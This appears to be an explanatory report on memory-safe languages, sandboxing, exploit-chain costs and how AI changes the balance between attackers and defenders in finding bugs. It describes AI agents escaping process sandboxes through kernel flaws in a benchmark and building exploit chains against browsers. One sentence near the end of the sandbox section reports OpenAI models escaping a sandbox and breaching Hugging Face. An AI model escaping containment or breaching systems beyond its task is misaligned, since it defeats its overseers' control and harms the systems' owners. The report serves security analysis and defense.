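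## Memory-safe languages

Memory-safe languages rule out a class of mistakes in how programs use memory, including buffer overflows and use-after-free errors, which attackers have exploited for decades.

### Buffer overflows and use-after-free errors

A program keeps its data in a row of numbered bytes. Suppose it sets aside 16 bytes for a user's name, and the next byte records whether the user is an administrator, with 0 meaning no. If an attacker enters a 17-byte name and the program copies it without checking the length, the last byte overwrites the 0 and the attacker becomes an administrator. This is called a buffer overflow. A longer name might overwrite the address of the code the program will run next, which lets the attacker take over the program.

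In a use-after-free, a program uses a block of memory after freeing it. For example, it might reserve a block for a network connection and free the block when the connection closes, but keep a pointer to it (a record of its address). Another part of the program then gets the same block and fills it with text the attacker sent. If the program follows the old pointer, it will treat that text as the details of a connection, which may include the address of code to run.

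C and C++ permit both errors because a pointer in these languages is usually just an address. It doesn't record how many bytes the program may use there, or whether the program has already freed them. Checking every access would slow the program down, so the languages leave the checks to the programmer, who also decides when to free each block of memory. A large program frees memory in thousands of places.

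According to the security vendor ThreatDown, memory errors tend to be more severe than other flaws and easier to reach remotely, and attackers are more likely to exploit them.

### Garbage collection

Java, Python and JavaScript prevent use-after-free errors with a garbage collector, which frees memory instead of the programmer. The collector periodically starts from the variables the program is using, follows every pointer it can reach from them, and frees only the blocks it didn't reach. These languages also check each position in a list before using it, so a position outside the list causes an error message instead of an overflow.

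A garbage collector uses processor time and extra memory, and it can pause the program at a bad moment. The overhead and pauses are often unacceptable in operating systems, device drivers and video decoders, most of which are still written in C or C++.

### Rust's rules

Rust provides the same protection without a collector. Its compiler enforces three rules before the program ever runs:

- Every value has one owner, a variable that is responsible for it. When the owner goes out of use, the program frees the memory automatically, and only once.
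- Other code can borrow the value through a reference. A value can have many references that only read it, or a single one that can change it, but never both at once.
- No reference may outlast the value it refers to.

The compiler rejects this program:

```rust
let mut names = vec!["Ana", "Ben"];
let first = &names[0];
names.push("Cleo");
println!("{first}");
```

The first line makes a list of two names, and the second borrows the first entry. The list has room for only two entries, so adding Cleo would make the program copy the list to a larger block of memory and free the old one. The last line would then print from freed memory. The compiler reports that the third line changes the list while `first` is still borrowing from it. Printing the name before adding Cleo would be fine. The equivalent C++ program compiles without errors or warnings.

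Real programs contain this mistake. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) lists bugs in Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, from when it was written in Zig, a language that leaves memory management to the programmer. In one, adding an entry to a table moved the table in memory while other code still held pointers to its old location.

The ownership rules add no work while the program runs. But the compiler usually can't determine in advance which list positions a program will use, so Rust checks those at run time and stops the program if one is out of range. An attacker may be able to use this to crash the program, but not to take it over.

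### How common memory errors are

Microsoft reported in 2019 that memory errors made up about 70 percent of the vulnerabilities it catalogued each year. ThreatDown gives the same share for serious security bugs in Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser. Both figures cover only known flaws, and they probably overstate the share of memory errors among all flaws. Memory errors often crash a program, so automated testing detects them more easily than, say, mistakes in file permissions.

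Android has the best record of what happens when developers change languages. Its yearly count of memory vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, and The Hacker News (2025) reports fewer than 50 for 2024. Over the same period, their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76 to 24 percent. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) puts the share for 2025 below 20 percent. The count fell by more than three-quarters, so the drop in share isn't just the result of other flaws becoming more common. Rust isn't the only reason for the improvement, because Android also had other protections, such as a memory allocator that makes overflows harder to exploit.

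The memory errors that remain can be very serious. The Hacker News' *Google Fixes Android Video Decoder and IMS Flaws That Could Allow RCE* (2026) covers a December update that fixed 85 flaws of all kinds. Two could let a remote attacker run code on a phone without any action by its user. RodHat's *Android 17 QPR2* (2026) describes both as memory errors, one in a video decoder and the other in the system that carriers use for calls.

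### Why old code gets safer

Android's memory vulnerabilities declined even though its developers kept adding code in unsafe languages. According to ThreatDown, Google's explanation is that vulnerabilities decay exponentially. People gradually find and fix flaws in unchanged code, so most remaining flaws are in new code.

Developers can remove most memory errors without rewriting a whole program. Suppose a program's developers write all new code in Rust, and half of its remaining memory flaws disappear every two years. A quarter of the flaws will be left after four years and about 3 percent after ten. Android's decline from 2019 to 2024 was close to this rate.

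However, the decay depends on how people search. A stronger AI model may easily find a flaw that ten years of testing missed, so old code may be less safe than its record suggests. For example, old bugs turned up when Anthropic had Claude write proofs about 123 libraries.

### Flaws per million lines

Vander Stoep also compares the density of memory vulnerabilities in Android's Rust code with that in its C and C++ code. By late 2025, Android had about 5 million lines of Rust, in which developers had found one potential memory vulnerability, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical density for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million lines.

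The single Rust case was a buffer overflow in the image library CrabbyAVIF. Google fixed the bug before any public release, and Android's allocator would have made it impossible to exploit anyway. The allocator surrounds large blocks with inaccessible memory, and an overflow that reaches this memory crashes the program.

A single flaw found in the Rust code is a small sample, but chance can't explain the difference. Even if the true rate were high enough to produce five or six flaws in that much code, Rust's density would still be roughly a thousandth of C's. A more serious problem is that the Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to find its flaws. The two languages also do different jobs in Android. These biases could easily make the true ratio smaller than a thousand, but it is hard to see how they could account for most of it. Google (2022) had found no memory vulnerabilities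 in Android's first 1.5 million lines of Rust. At the rate for C and C++, that much code would eventually produce about 1,500.

Android's developers also work faster in Rust. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes spend about 25 percent less time in review than C++ changes, and that developers undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. The comparison matches changes by size and covers much the same developers, though the work wasn't assigned at random.

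### What Rust doesn't prevent

Some code has to do things the compiler can't check, such as controlling hardware or calling a function in C. Rust allows this inside blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer is responsible for following the rules. About 4 percent of Android's Rust code, or roughly 200,000 lines, is in these blocks. At the rate for C and C++, those lines would contain about 200 memory vulnerabilities, but people had found only one. Vander Stoep suggests the rate is lower because unsafe blocks keep most of Rust's checks and get extra scrutiny from reviewers.

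Rust's guarantee also doesn't cover the older code that a Rust program calls. About 20 percent of Bun was already in C++ before the rewrite, and Bun still depends on a JavaScript engine and other libraries in C and C++. An overflow in one of these libraries can corrupt memory anywhere in the program.

The compiler also cannot check whether a program does what it is supposed to do. Ubuntu, a version of Linux, recently replaced its basic commands for copying, moving and deleting files with ones written in Rust. Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026) reports that an audit of the new code found 113 issues, and that Ubuntu's maker disclosed 44 vulnerabilities as a result, none of which was a memory error. One let the delete command bypass the safeguard against erasing the entire system. In others, the program checked a file's location before acting on the file, and an attacker could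 substitute a different file in between.

Two of Linux's leading developers disagree about how much Rust helps security. Greg Kroah-Hartman estimates that it would have caught 80 percent of the kernel's past vulnerabilities. Linus Torvalds says it fixes "a few easy bugs" and leaves the logic errors. Both could be right, since easy bugs may have caused most of those vulnerabilities. Rust accounts for only 0.39 percent of the kernel's 31 million lines, so it has had little effect so far.

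### Memory tagging and CHERI

Hardware can protect C and C++ programs without a rewrite. In Arm's version of memory tagging, the processor attaches a tag from 0 to 15 to every 16 bytes of memory. When a program reserves a block, the block and its pointer get the same tag. The processor compares the two tags at each access and can stop the program if they differ. Freeing the block changes its tag, so an old pointer's tag usually no longer matches.

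The tags take up about 3 percent of memory. How much they slow programs depends on the chip and the setting. Programs run faster if the processor reports mismatches after a short delay, but an attack may succeed before the report arrives. Apple made a stricter form, which checks immediately, standard in the iPhone 17.

There are only 16 tags, so a stray pointer has about a 1 in 16 chance of matching by accident. An attacker who can learn the tag doesn't need to guess. TikTag, a Spectre-like attack published in 2024, revealed tags on Arm chips in under four seconds with a success rate above 95 percent. Memory tagging is therefore more useful against unskilled attackers than against the best ones.

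CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, replaces each pointer with a capability, which contains the address, the limits of the memory block and what the program may do there. The processor enforces those limits at every access, so the protection doesn't rely on chance. A hidden bit marks each capability as genuine, so an attacker can't create one by writing the right numbers into memory. To stop use-after-free errors, the system also has to search memory from time to time and cancel capabilities for freed blocks.

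A CHERI capability takes 128 bits instead of the 64 of an ordinary pointer, so programs with many pointers need more memory. On Arm's prototype chip, Morello, slowdowns ranged from a few percent to more than ten, depending on the program. Adapting software is easier. Cambridge researchers moved about 6 million lines of desktop software to CHERI by changing roughly 0.026 percent of them. But the protection needs new processors, which almost no devices have.

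Neither system normally protects one part of a block from another. If the user's name and the administrator byte were in the same block, the 17-byte name would still overwrite that byte. Rust would stop it because it checks against the length of the name field itself.

Another option is to convert C code into a safer dialect, in which programmers add notes about how the program uses memory. Adding these notes by hand is tedious, so *LLM Assistance for Memory Safety* (Mohammed, Lal and colleagues) proposes using language models to help.

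### Translating C with AI

Older automatic translators could turn C into Rust, but most of the result was unsafe code, which defeated the purpose. TRACTOR, a DARPA program, aims to automate translation into safe Rust. Its name stands for Translating All C to Rust. Arvinte and Cornelius (2026), in *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, describe the tool that Intel built for it:

1. Ordinary software divides the C program into functions and data structures, and orders them so that each comes after the ones it depends on.
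2. A language model translates one piece at a time. The compiler rejects any unsafe code, and the model tries again.
3. Temporary wrappers connect the new Rust to the remaining C, so the tool can test the mixed program at every stage.
4. Once everything is in Rust, the tool removes the wrappers.

Intel tried this on 80 small C projects that DARPA's evaluators had chosen for their difficult use of memory. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 75 of the translations passed all their tests, and with GPT-5.4, 70 did. Much stronger models are now available.

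Intel also translated a 112,000-line program for managing versions of software, this time without using its tests. The model's work cost about $2,500. The result contained no unsafe code, but some commands crashed immediately. In one place, the program checked whether two items were at the same address when it should have compared their contents. The translation also left several functions unfinished. Repairs took eight hours of human work and $6.50 of AI use. Afterward, the command Intel checked most closely gave exactly the right output.

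The compiler caught every use of unsafe code, but the program's incorrect behavior showed up only when it ran. Test suites for C programs are often incomplete, so Intel had Claude Mythos Preview write tests for 68 libraries. On average, the tests covered 88 percent of the branches in the code, and they cost $13 per library.

### Bun and Copilot

The two best-known rewrites of 2026 were much larger. Sumner, Bun's creator, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days. About 64 copies of the model worked at once, and two other copies looked for errors in each piece of code. The model use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner, who works for Anthropic, estimates that three engineers would have needed a year.

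GitHub rewrote the software that runs its Copilot coding agent in about 14.5 weeks. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the AI use cost $120,000 and the lead engineer spent about three weeks on the project. Other engineers reviewed the work, though *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) notes that no human read all of the code.

| Program | Original language | Lines of Rust | AI cost | Effect on memory safety |
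|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel's test program | C | 116,000 | About $2,500 | No unsafe code |
| Bun | Zig | About 780,000 | About $165,000 | About 4 percent unsafe, plus C and C++ libraries |
| Copilot agent software | TypeScript | More than 800,000 | About $120,000 | Little change, as TypeScript is already memory-safe |

GitHub wanted software that ran faster and that other programs could include directly, so its rewrite is evidence about cost more than about security.

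The best available measurements of flaws in translated code come from Bun's rewrite from Zig to Rust. The rewrite introduced 19 known bugs, all since fixed, and the new version fixes 128 bugs from the old one. Most of the new bugs came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. Another, a miscalculated list position, was already in the Zig version. On macOS and Linux, that version ran without position checks and could have written past the end of the list, whereas the Rust version stopped. These counts include everything from memory leaks to help text in the wrong color, so they can't be compared with Android's vulnerability densities.

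Bitfield Consulting's *Rewriting the world in Rust* argues that translation is the easy part, and that engineers still have to check about 13,000 unsafe blocks in Bun. After the rewrite, for example, a testing tool found that a Bun function marked as safe could leave a reference to freed memory. The developers marked the function unsafe and documented how to use it, so the compiler no longer guarantees that its callers are correct. Even so, the new version was reliable enough for Anthropic to put it in its coding tool, Claude Code, in June. Willison (2026) confirmed its inclusion by finding the names of Rust files inside the program.

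### Is it now cheap to convert old code?

AI has made the translation itself cheap. Translating Intel's program cost about 2 cents per line, and translating Bun cost about 31 cents. At those rates, the AI work to translate the Linux kernel's 31 million lines would cost between $700,000 and $10 million. Checking the result would be much harder. Bun's tests make more than a million checks, and because they are written in TypeScript, they worked on the new version without changes. But the kernel has to run on thousands of kinds of hardware, and nobody has tests that cover them all.

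Rewriting old code also loses some of the benefit of years of fixes. Ubuntu replaced commands that had been fixed over decades with Rust versions, which introduced 44 new vulnerabilities. A rewrite makes most sense for code that handles data from untrusted sources and still produces memory errors, such as a video decoder. Chromium has already replaced its code for reading PNG images and web fonts with Rust versions. For code that nobody has changed in fifteen years, hardware protection or a sandbox may be a better choice.

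Choosing a memory-safe language is easier for new code. AI now writes much of it, which makes Rust's strict rules less of a burden on developers, so they have fewer reasons to start a project in C or C++.

### Why stronger attackers gain nothing

Fixing flaws one at a time only slows attackers down, as in Anderson's model, and a more capable AI can make up for the delay. But if a program is written entirely in safe Rust and the compiler works correctly, it has no memory flaws to find, however capable the attacker is.

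Unlike encryption, memory safety still works if an attacker can search quickly. It also takes little effort to maintain, because the compiler checks each new version in minutes, however capable the attacker is.

The guarantee still depends on the correctness of a trusted base, which includes the compiler, the unsafe blocks, the processor and any libraries written in other languages. A strong attacker will concentrate on these, but the defender can too. Bun has about 27,000 lines in unsafe blocks, few enough for AI models to review repeatedly and perhaps, in time, to prove correct.

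Attackers can also turn to logic errors, but these are often less useful. A mistake in a permission rule usually gives an attacker only what that rule controlled, while a memory error may give control of the whole program. Attackers also combine memory errors to get through several layers of defense. Vander Stoep argues that making memory errors rare strengthens the other layers, including the sandboxes that contain the remaining unsafe code.

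## Sandboxes and isolation

A sandbox protects the rest of a computer from a program with undiscovered or unfixed flaws, even if an attacker already controls that program.

### Trusting a boundary instead of a program

Chrome's renderer, which displays web pages, runs code from every site a user visits and reads dozens of complicated file formats. Because nobody can show that it has no flaws, Chrome runs it in a sandbox, where it can't open files or start other programs. When a page needs to save a download, the renderer has to send a request to a more trusted part of Chrome, which can reject it.

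Users still depend on the boundary, the code that enforces the restrictions and answers requests from inside the sandbox. If flaws are equally common in both, a boundary of 50,000 lines has 1 percent as many flaws as a sandboxed program of 5 million lines. A defender who moves a fixed budget from the program to the boundary can examine each line a hundred times as closely. The attacker now needs a flaw in the program and another in the boundary.

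A sandbox doesn't protect anything the program inside it already has. An attacker who takes over a browser's renderer while it displays a bank statement can read the statement without escaping the sandbox.

### Processes and system-call filters

An operating system runs each program as a process with its own memory, which other processes normally can't read. To do anything outside that memory, a process makes a system call, a request to the operating system's kernel. Linux has more than 300 kinds of system call, and a filter can block all but the few a program needs. A video decoder, for example, needs to receive compressed data and return pictures, but not to open a network connection.

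Only permitted system calls and messages to other processes can cross the sandbox's boundary. The filter, the kernel and the processes that receive the messages must all be correct for the isolation to hold. Calculations inside the sandbox run at full speed because the kernel checks only system calls. Programs slow down mainly when they exchange many small messages with other processes.

Containers, which many companies use to run software on shared servers, work in a similar way. Each container has its own view of the files and processes on a machine, but all of them use the same kernel.

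### Virtual machines

A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own kernel. An attacker who takes over that kernel controls only the virtual machine, and still has to get through the software and processor features that separate it from the real machine.

Brooker (2020), an engineer on Amazon's Firecracker, describes a traditional choice between virtual machines, with strong security and high overhead, and containers, with weaker security and very little overhead. Firecracker aims to provide the security of a virtual machine with overhead close to a container's. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, included only the features its customers' short-lived programs need. Agache and colleagues' *Firecracker* (2020) reports that the software has about 50,000 lines of Rust, compared with more than 1.4 million lines for QEMU, a general-purpose alternative.

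Network packets and blocks of disk data cross the boundary through a few simple emulated devices. Isolation depends on the correctness of Firecracker, the processor, and KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. Lin (2026), in *Paper Notes*, reports an overhead of about 3 megabytes of memory per machine and 125 milliseconds to start one. Disk access slowed more, because the 2020 version handled requests one at a time and reached only a small fraction of the hardware's speed.

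### WebAssembly

WebAssembly is a code format that lets a browser or server run an untrusted module inside an existing process. The module gets a block of memory, and every address it uses is a position within that block, so it cannot refer to memory outside it. The only outside functions it can call are those the surrounding program supplies.

Only calls to functions supplied by the surrounding program, and the results of those calls, may cross a WebAssembly module's boundary. This isolation depends on the correctness of both the supplied functions and the compiler that turns the module into machine instructions. A buffer overflow in C code compiled to WebAssembly can still corrupt the module's own data, but not the surrounding program's.

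Calls across the boundary of a WebAssembly sandbox are much faster than messages between processes, but code inside the sandbox runs more slowly. In 2019 Abhinav Jangda and colleagues found that a standard set of programs ran on average 45 percent slower as WebAssembly in Firefox than as ordinary machine code, and 55 percent slower in Chrome. Compilers have since improved.

Chrome applies a similar idea to V8, the engine that runs JavaScript. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) explains that V8 keeps most JavaScript objects in a reserved region of memory and stores many pointers as positions within that region. An attacker who corrupts an object may gain control of the region but not of the whole renderer. This inner sandbox sits inside the renderer's own process sandbox.

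### Browser site isolation

Browsers used to put pages from different sites in the same renderer process. An attacker who took over that process through one page could read data from the others, and Spectre made such theft possible even without a bug in the browser. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes how Chrome moved each site into its own process.

Pages can still exchange messages, and a renderer can request its site's data. The trusted browser process checks each request. Oskov (2019), in *Site Isolation*, warns that a hijacked renderer may give false information, so the browser process must keep its own record of which site each renderer may access. Site isolation also relies on the operating system and the processor to keep processes apart.

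The main drawback of site isolation is that it uses more memory, 10 to 13 percent more in real use according to a Google estimate quoted by Chrome Unboxed. This limited how widely Google could deploy it. According to Chromium's documentation, Chrome 67 isolated every site on desktop computers. Chrome 77 added site isolation on Android, but only on phones with at least 2 gigabytes of memory and only for sites where users log in.

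### Capability systems

An ordinary program has most of its user's permissions, so a text editor can usually read every file the user owns, although it needs only the one being edited. In a capability system, a program starts with no access. It can use an object only if it holds a capability, an unforgeable token that identifies the object and allows certain actions. CHERI applies this rule to memory, while operating systems built on seL4 apply it to files, devices and connections between programs.

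Capabilities also prevent an attacker from misusing another program's permissions. In 1988 Norm Hardy described a shared computer whose compiler had permission to write in the directory containing the billing records. A user named the billing file as the output file, and the compiler overwrote it. In a capability system, the user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and would not have had one for the billing file.

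A program can act across the boundary only in ways its capabilities allow. The kernel that tracks these capabilities must be correct, as seL4 has been proved to be, and so must the program that hands them out. The checks are fast, and a message between two programs on seL4 takes less than a microsecond. Adopting capabilities takes a lot of work, mainly because engineers have to redesign software that expects to open any file by name.

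### The arithmetic of layers

Engineers often put one sandbox inside another. If three layers each fail 1 percent of the time and their failures are independent, the probability that all three fail together is 0.01³, or one in a million.

Now suppose there is also a 0.1 percent chance of a flaw that defeats all three at once. The total becomes

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001001,

or about one in a thousand. A fourth independent layer would barely change this, while halving the chance of the shared flaw would halve the total. Two layers that rely on the same kernel, library or administrator's password may therefore add much less security than their number suggests.

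Even when layers are independent, the attacker's effort may add up rather than multiply. Suppose a sandbox has three layers, and each takes 100 attempts on average to get through. An attacker who has to pass all three at once, without learning which one stopped an attempt, needs a million attempts on average. An attacker who can practice on each layer separately needs 300. Real attackers can usually practice this way, because anyone can install Chrome and turn off its protections one at a time. An extra layer then adds to the attacker's work, whereas an extra bit in an encryption key doubles it.

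An exploit chain is a set of exploits that together cross every layer. Another advantage of layers is that fixing any one of the flaws the chain uses breaks it.

### What exploit chains cost

The rewards companies pay for reported flaws roughly indicate how much isolation raises the cost of an attack. *Google quadruples Chrome bug bounty base pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists rewards for individual Chrome flaws, and SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* gives the reward for a full exploit chain. Apple announced its current rewards in 2025.

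| What a researcher demonstrates | Maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Flaw in Chrome's V8 sandbox | $5,000 |
| Memory error in Chrome's renderer | $8,000 |
| Flaw that escapes Chrome's process sandbox | $20,000 |
| Full Chrome chain | $250,000 |
| Takeover of Safari's renderer and escape from its sandbox | $300,000 |
| Escape from an iPhone app's sandbox that also defeats the system's core memory protection | $500,000 |
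| Full iPhone chain that needs no action by the user | $2 million |

The first three rewards total $33,000, far less than the $250,000 for a full chain. Part of the difference pays for turning flaws into a reliable attack. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) reports that Google pays $10,000 for a working exploit of V8 alone, even if it uses a flaw that Google has already fixed.

The reward for a full chain has roughly tripled after inflation since 2012, when Google offered $60,000 (Chromium Blog, 2012). Google has also paid $250,000 for a single sandbox escape (Cimpanu, 2025, *Researcher scores $250,000 for Chrome bug*). These rewards may differ from what an attack costs. Apple says that the spyware chains it sees in real attacks on iPhones cost millions of dollars to develop.

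Programs without these layers take much less work to attack. Calif's *MAD Bugs* describes how Claude built an attack on Ladybird, a young browser, in hours. Any one of three protections in Safari would have stopped the same attack. Hacktron's *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* (2026) describes an attack on the messaging app Discord, which included an old copy of Chrome and ran its main window without a sandbox. The attack needed only two flaws, and it took $2,283 in AI charges and about 20 hours of human help. The old copy of Chrome also made the attack easier, because attackers could use flaws that Google had already fixed.

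### Where isolation breaks

Containers and process sandboxes on a machine share its Linux kernel, so a flaw in that kernel may let an attacker out of all of them. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller et al., 2026) started AI agents inside a process sandbox and gave them 193 known kernel flaws. GPT-5.5 escaped using 22 of the flaws, and 8 of those attacks still worked with further protections turned on. A virtual machine adds a barrier, but its security still depends on the part of the host's kernel that runs it.

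The more kinds of request a boundary accepts, the more code an attacker can reach. PWNAI Research's *CVE-2026-106378* describes a Chrome sandbox on Apple computers that let the graphics process contact a system service it needed for drawing. The sandbox didn't limit what the process could ask for, and the service could do far more than draw. Code outside a sandbox may also trust data from inside it too much. One flaw in a recent Chrome exploit chain was in an image decoder that assumed some data couldn't change, although the V8 sandbox had never guaranteed that.

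If a user lets an app read their photos and connect to the internet, the app can send all the photos to a criminal even when its sandbox works as designed. People grant these permissions because they want the app to work, and they can't easily tell what else it will do with the access.

Virtual machines and processes on the same chip share caches and other components, so Spectre and similar attacks may let one read another's data. Oskov listed leaks between processes as a remaining limitation of site isolation. A cloud customer can avoid sharing a processor with other customers by renting a whole machine, but this costs more.

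AI agents also left test environments in 2026, as Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its models escaped a sandbox and breached Hugging Face*, reports.

### What a more capable attacker changes

The security company XBOW has used AI to build exploit chains quickly. Dolan-Gavitt, who led the work, estimates that a team of four used to need six to nine months to build a full Chrome chain. XBOW's first took two months. In August 2026 it built another in six days, using three previously unknown flaws to cross both of Chrome's sandboxes, and Google paid it $250,000. The AI use cost about $40,000. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) notes that months of preparation preceded the six-day build.

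Because each layer could be attacked separately, XBOW's agents worked on different layers in parallel, while its researchers chose the targets and decided which pieces to combine. Google already knew about one of the flaws, but the team had prepared replacements.

Other teams have had similar success, though not always as fast. Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* describes a Chrome exploit chain of five flaws that took three months of part-time work with several AI models and earned $117,000. Ticong's *Claude Builds Five Exploit Chains Across Major Platforms* (October 2026) reports that Claude built chains against Chrome, Safari, Windows and Linux in controlled tests.

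Stronger models also keep more of their successful attacks when defenders turn on more protections. Wang and colleagues reran successful attacks on V8 with its sandbox on and memory addresses randomized. GPT-5.4's successes fell from 15 to 0 and GPT-5.5's from 27 to 3, but Claude Mythos Preview's fell only from 38 to 17. The test combined both protections, so it doesn't measure the effect of the sandbox alone. All three models are now well behind the best.

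Layers can magnify such improvements. Suppose an attacker must get through three independent layers, with a 10 percent chance of having a usable flaw in any given one. The chance of having a complete chain is then 0.1 percent. If better AI raises the chance for each layer to 50 percent, the chance of a complete chain rises to 12.5 percent, so a fivefold gain against each layer becomes a 125-fold gain against the whole system. A defender who makes flaws rarer benefits from the same multiplication, and if one layer has no usable flaw, no complete chain exists.

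Defenders are therefore trying to shrink their boundaries. Apple says it has cut off Safari's renderer from thousands of system connections that the renderer could once use directly. Attack & Defense's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) says Firefox will put its graphics code in a separate sandboxed process on every operating system this year. A flaw in that code will no longer give an attacker a full escape.

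Proof could go further, and AI has made it practical for boundaries of moderate size. At seL4's rate of 300 lines per person-year, verifying Firecracker's 50,000 lines would take about 170 person-years. At the rate of the AI-assisted xv6 project, two researchers could do it in about two years, though Firecracker may be harder or easier to verify than xv6, which is a teaching kernel. The proof would still depend on KVM and the processor being correct, and the boundaries of browsers and general-purpose kernels are much larger. Unless defenders shrink those boundaries or find and fix the flaws first, more capable AI will probably help attackers more than defenders.

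## Finding and fixing bugs when both sides have AI

Most software has no machine-checked proof of correctness, and breaking into it doesn't require solving a hard mathematical problem. Its users are safe only if somebody finds and fixes its flaws before attackers use them. AI now helps both attackers and defenders look for flaws, and equal improvements may still benefit one side more than the other.

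### Why more searching helps attackers first

In Anderson's example, more searching by both sides first helped the attacker and later the defender. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that the same pattern can arise in other conflicts. They give the example of a country that builds a wall along its border. A wall along half the border does little good, because invaders go around it. Doubling its length closes the gap, so the second half is worth far more than the first.

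When an attacker and a defender have each searched only a little for bugs, they rarely find the same ones, so the attacker can use almost everything it finds. As both search more, the defender eventually finds nearly every bug and leaves the attacker with very few.

The defender catches up only because the number of flaws is limited. Missile defense may lack such a limit. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of hitting. If the attacker fires 100 missiles, four will get through on average. If both sides fire ten times as many, 40 will get through, so the attacker gains whenever both sides increase their fire in proportion. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever fire enough interceptors to block every path. Much the same would happen with software if programmers added new flaws as fast as the searches improved.

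### A model with 100 flaws

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side finds any given flaw with probability p, and the two searches are independent. The defender fixes everything it finds. On average the attacker finds 100p flaws, and the defender has missed a fraction 1 − p of them, so the attacker can use

100p(1 − p).

This comes to 9 flaws when p is 0.1, 25 when it is 0.5, and 9 when it is 0.9. Equal improvements therefore help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and help the defender after that.

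One flaw may be enough for an attack, so the defender can still be at risk as the number falls. When each side finds 99 percent of the flaws, the attacker still has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one that the defender missed. At 99.9 percent, the chance is about 10 percent.

The basic model leaves out several factors that matter in practice. The table shows how each changes the average number of flaws an attacker can use against a machine.

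| Assumption | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 9 | 25 | 9 | 0 |
| 30 percent of machines stay unpatched | 9 | 33 | 33 | 30 |
| Same, and attackers also learn from patches | 12 | 40 | 36 | 30 |
| Basic model plus 20 new flaws the defender hasn't searched for | 11 | 35 | 27 | 20 |
| Basic model, but both sides get identical results on half of the flaws | 4.5 | 12.5 | 4.5 | 0 |

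**Unpatched machines.** If 30 percent of machines never get the fixes, a flaw that both sides have found still works on those machines. The average number of flaws the attacker can use per machine becomes 100p(1 − 0.7p), which is about 33 at p = 0.9 and still 30 at p = 1, when both sides find everything. The gap between patched and unpatched machines widens as p rises. At p = 0.9, the attacker can use 9 flaws against a patched machine and 90 against an unpatched one. At p = 1, the numbers are 0 and 100.

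**Learning from patches.** An attacker can compare a program before and after a patch to see what the defender fixed. The attacker can then break into unpatched machines using any flaw that either side has found. This matters most when p is low, because the defender's patches then reveal flaws the attacker had missed.

**New code.** Suppose programmers add 20 flaws after the defender's last search, and the attacker looks for them before the defender searches again. The attacker gains another 20p flaws, so the total no longer falls to zero with perfect search tools. If the programmers search new code before releasing it, the total becomes 120p(1 − p), which falls to zero with perfect tools.

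**Overlapping searches.** If the two sides get identical results on half of the flaws, perhaps because they use the same tool, the attacker can use only flaws from the other half. This halves every number in the basic model.

Memory-safe languages and proofs reduce the 100 flaws the model starts with, which helps under every one of these assumptions.

The model is static, but in practice new flaws, patches and attackers keep arriving. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models them over time and finds that security depends on the relative speeds of attack, discovery and patching. In its numerical example, AI speeds up both sides. Defenders become fast enough at patching but still discover flaws too slowly to keep up with attackers, and the expected number of exploits goes from finite to unlimited.

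### Vulnerability counts in 2026

By November 13, 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries that year in CVE, the public catalog of vulnerabilities (Cornelißen, *100.000 CVEs*, 2026). That is about twice the 48,150 that another tally gives for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to AI. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* notes that some of it comes from organizations adding old flaws to the catalog.

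VulnCheck also finds that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent, so a doubled total means twice as many exploited flaws.

Other counts of exploited flaws show slower growth. The US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities grew 37 percent faster than a year earlier, while the number of vulnerabilities published rose 105 percent (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Google counted 141 flaws disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). VulnCheck counted about 200 flaws exploited within 31 days of publication in its report on the first half of 2026, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024, according to The Next Web.

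These lists have different rules for what they include. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, does not calculate the ratio of exploited flaws to published ones, partly because more organizations can now issue CVE numbers. Still, none of the counts shows exploitation growing faster than discovery.

None of them measures the attacker's advantage in the model either. A flaw usually gets a CVE number after a defender learns about it, so the total mostly reflects what defenders have found. The 100p(1 − p) flaws that only the attacker knows about are missing until somebody notices an attack. Such flaws are called zero-days when attackers exploit them before the software's maker knows they exist.

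### Is there an end in sight?

Microsoft's monthly updates show no sign yet that defenders are close to finding every flaw, in which case further searches would turn up fewer and fewer. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026) gives an average of about 100 vulnerabilities a month before June, 975 in September and 1,415 in October. The October total is higher than Microsoft's previous record for a whole year, which was 1,261 in 2020 (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). Microsoft credits language models with the increase. Attackers had exploited only one of the October flaws before the fixes came out.

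Dontje, who works for Cisco's security group Talos, expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code. Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, expects AI to keep finding critical flaws for years, according to TechSpot's *AI will keep uncovering critical software flaws for years, says Cloudflare CEO* (2026). Both could be right, because there is so much old code that working through it could take years. A stronger model may also find flaws that earlier models couldn't, so a lull might only mean that current models have found all the flaws they can recognize.

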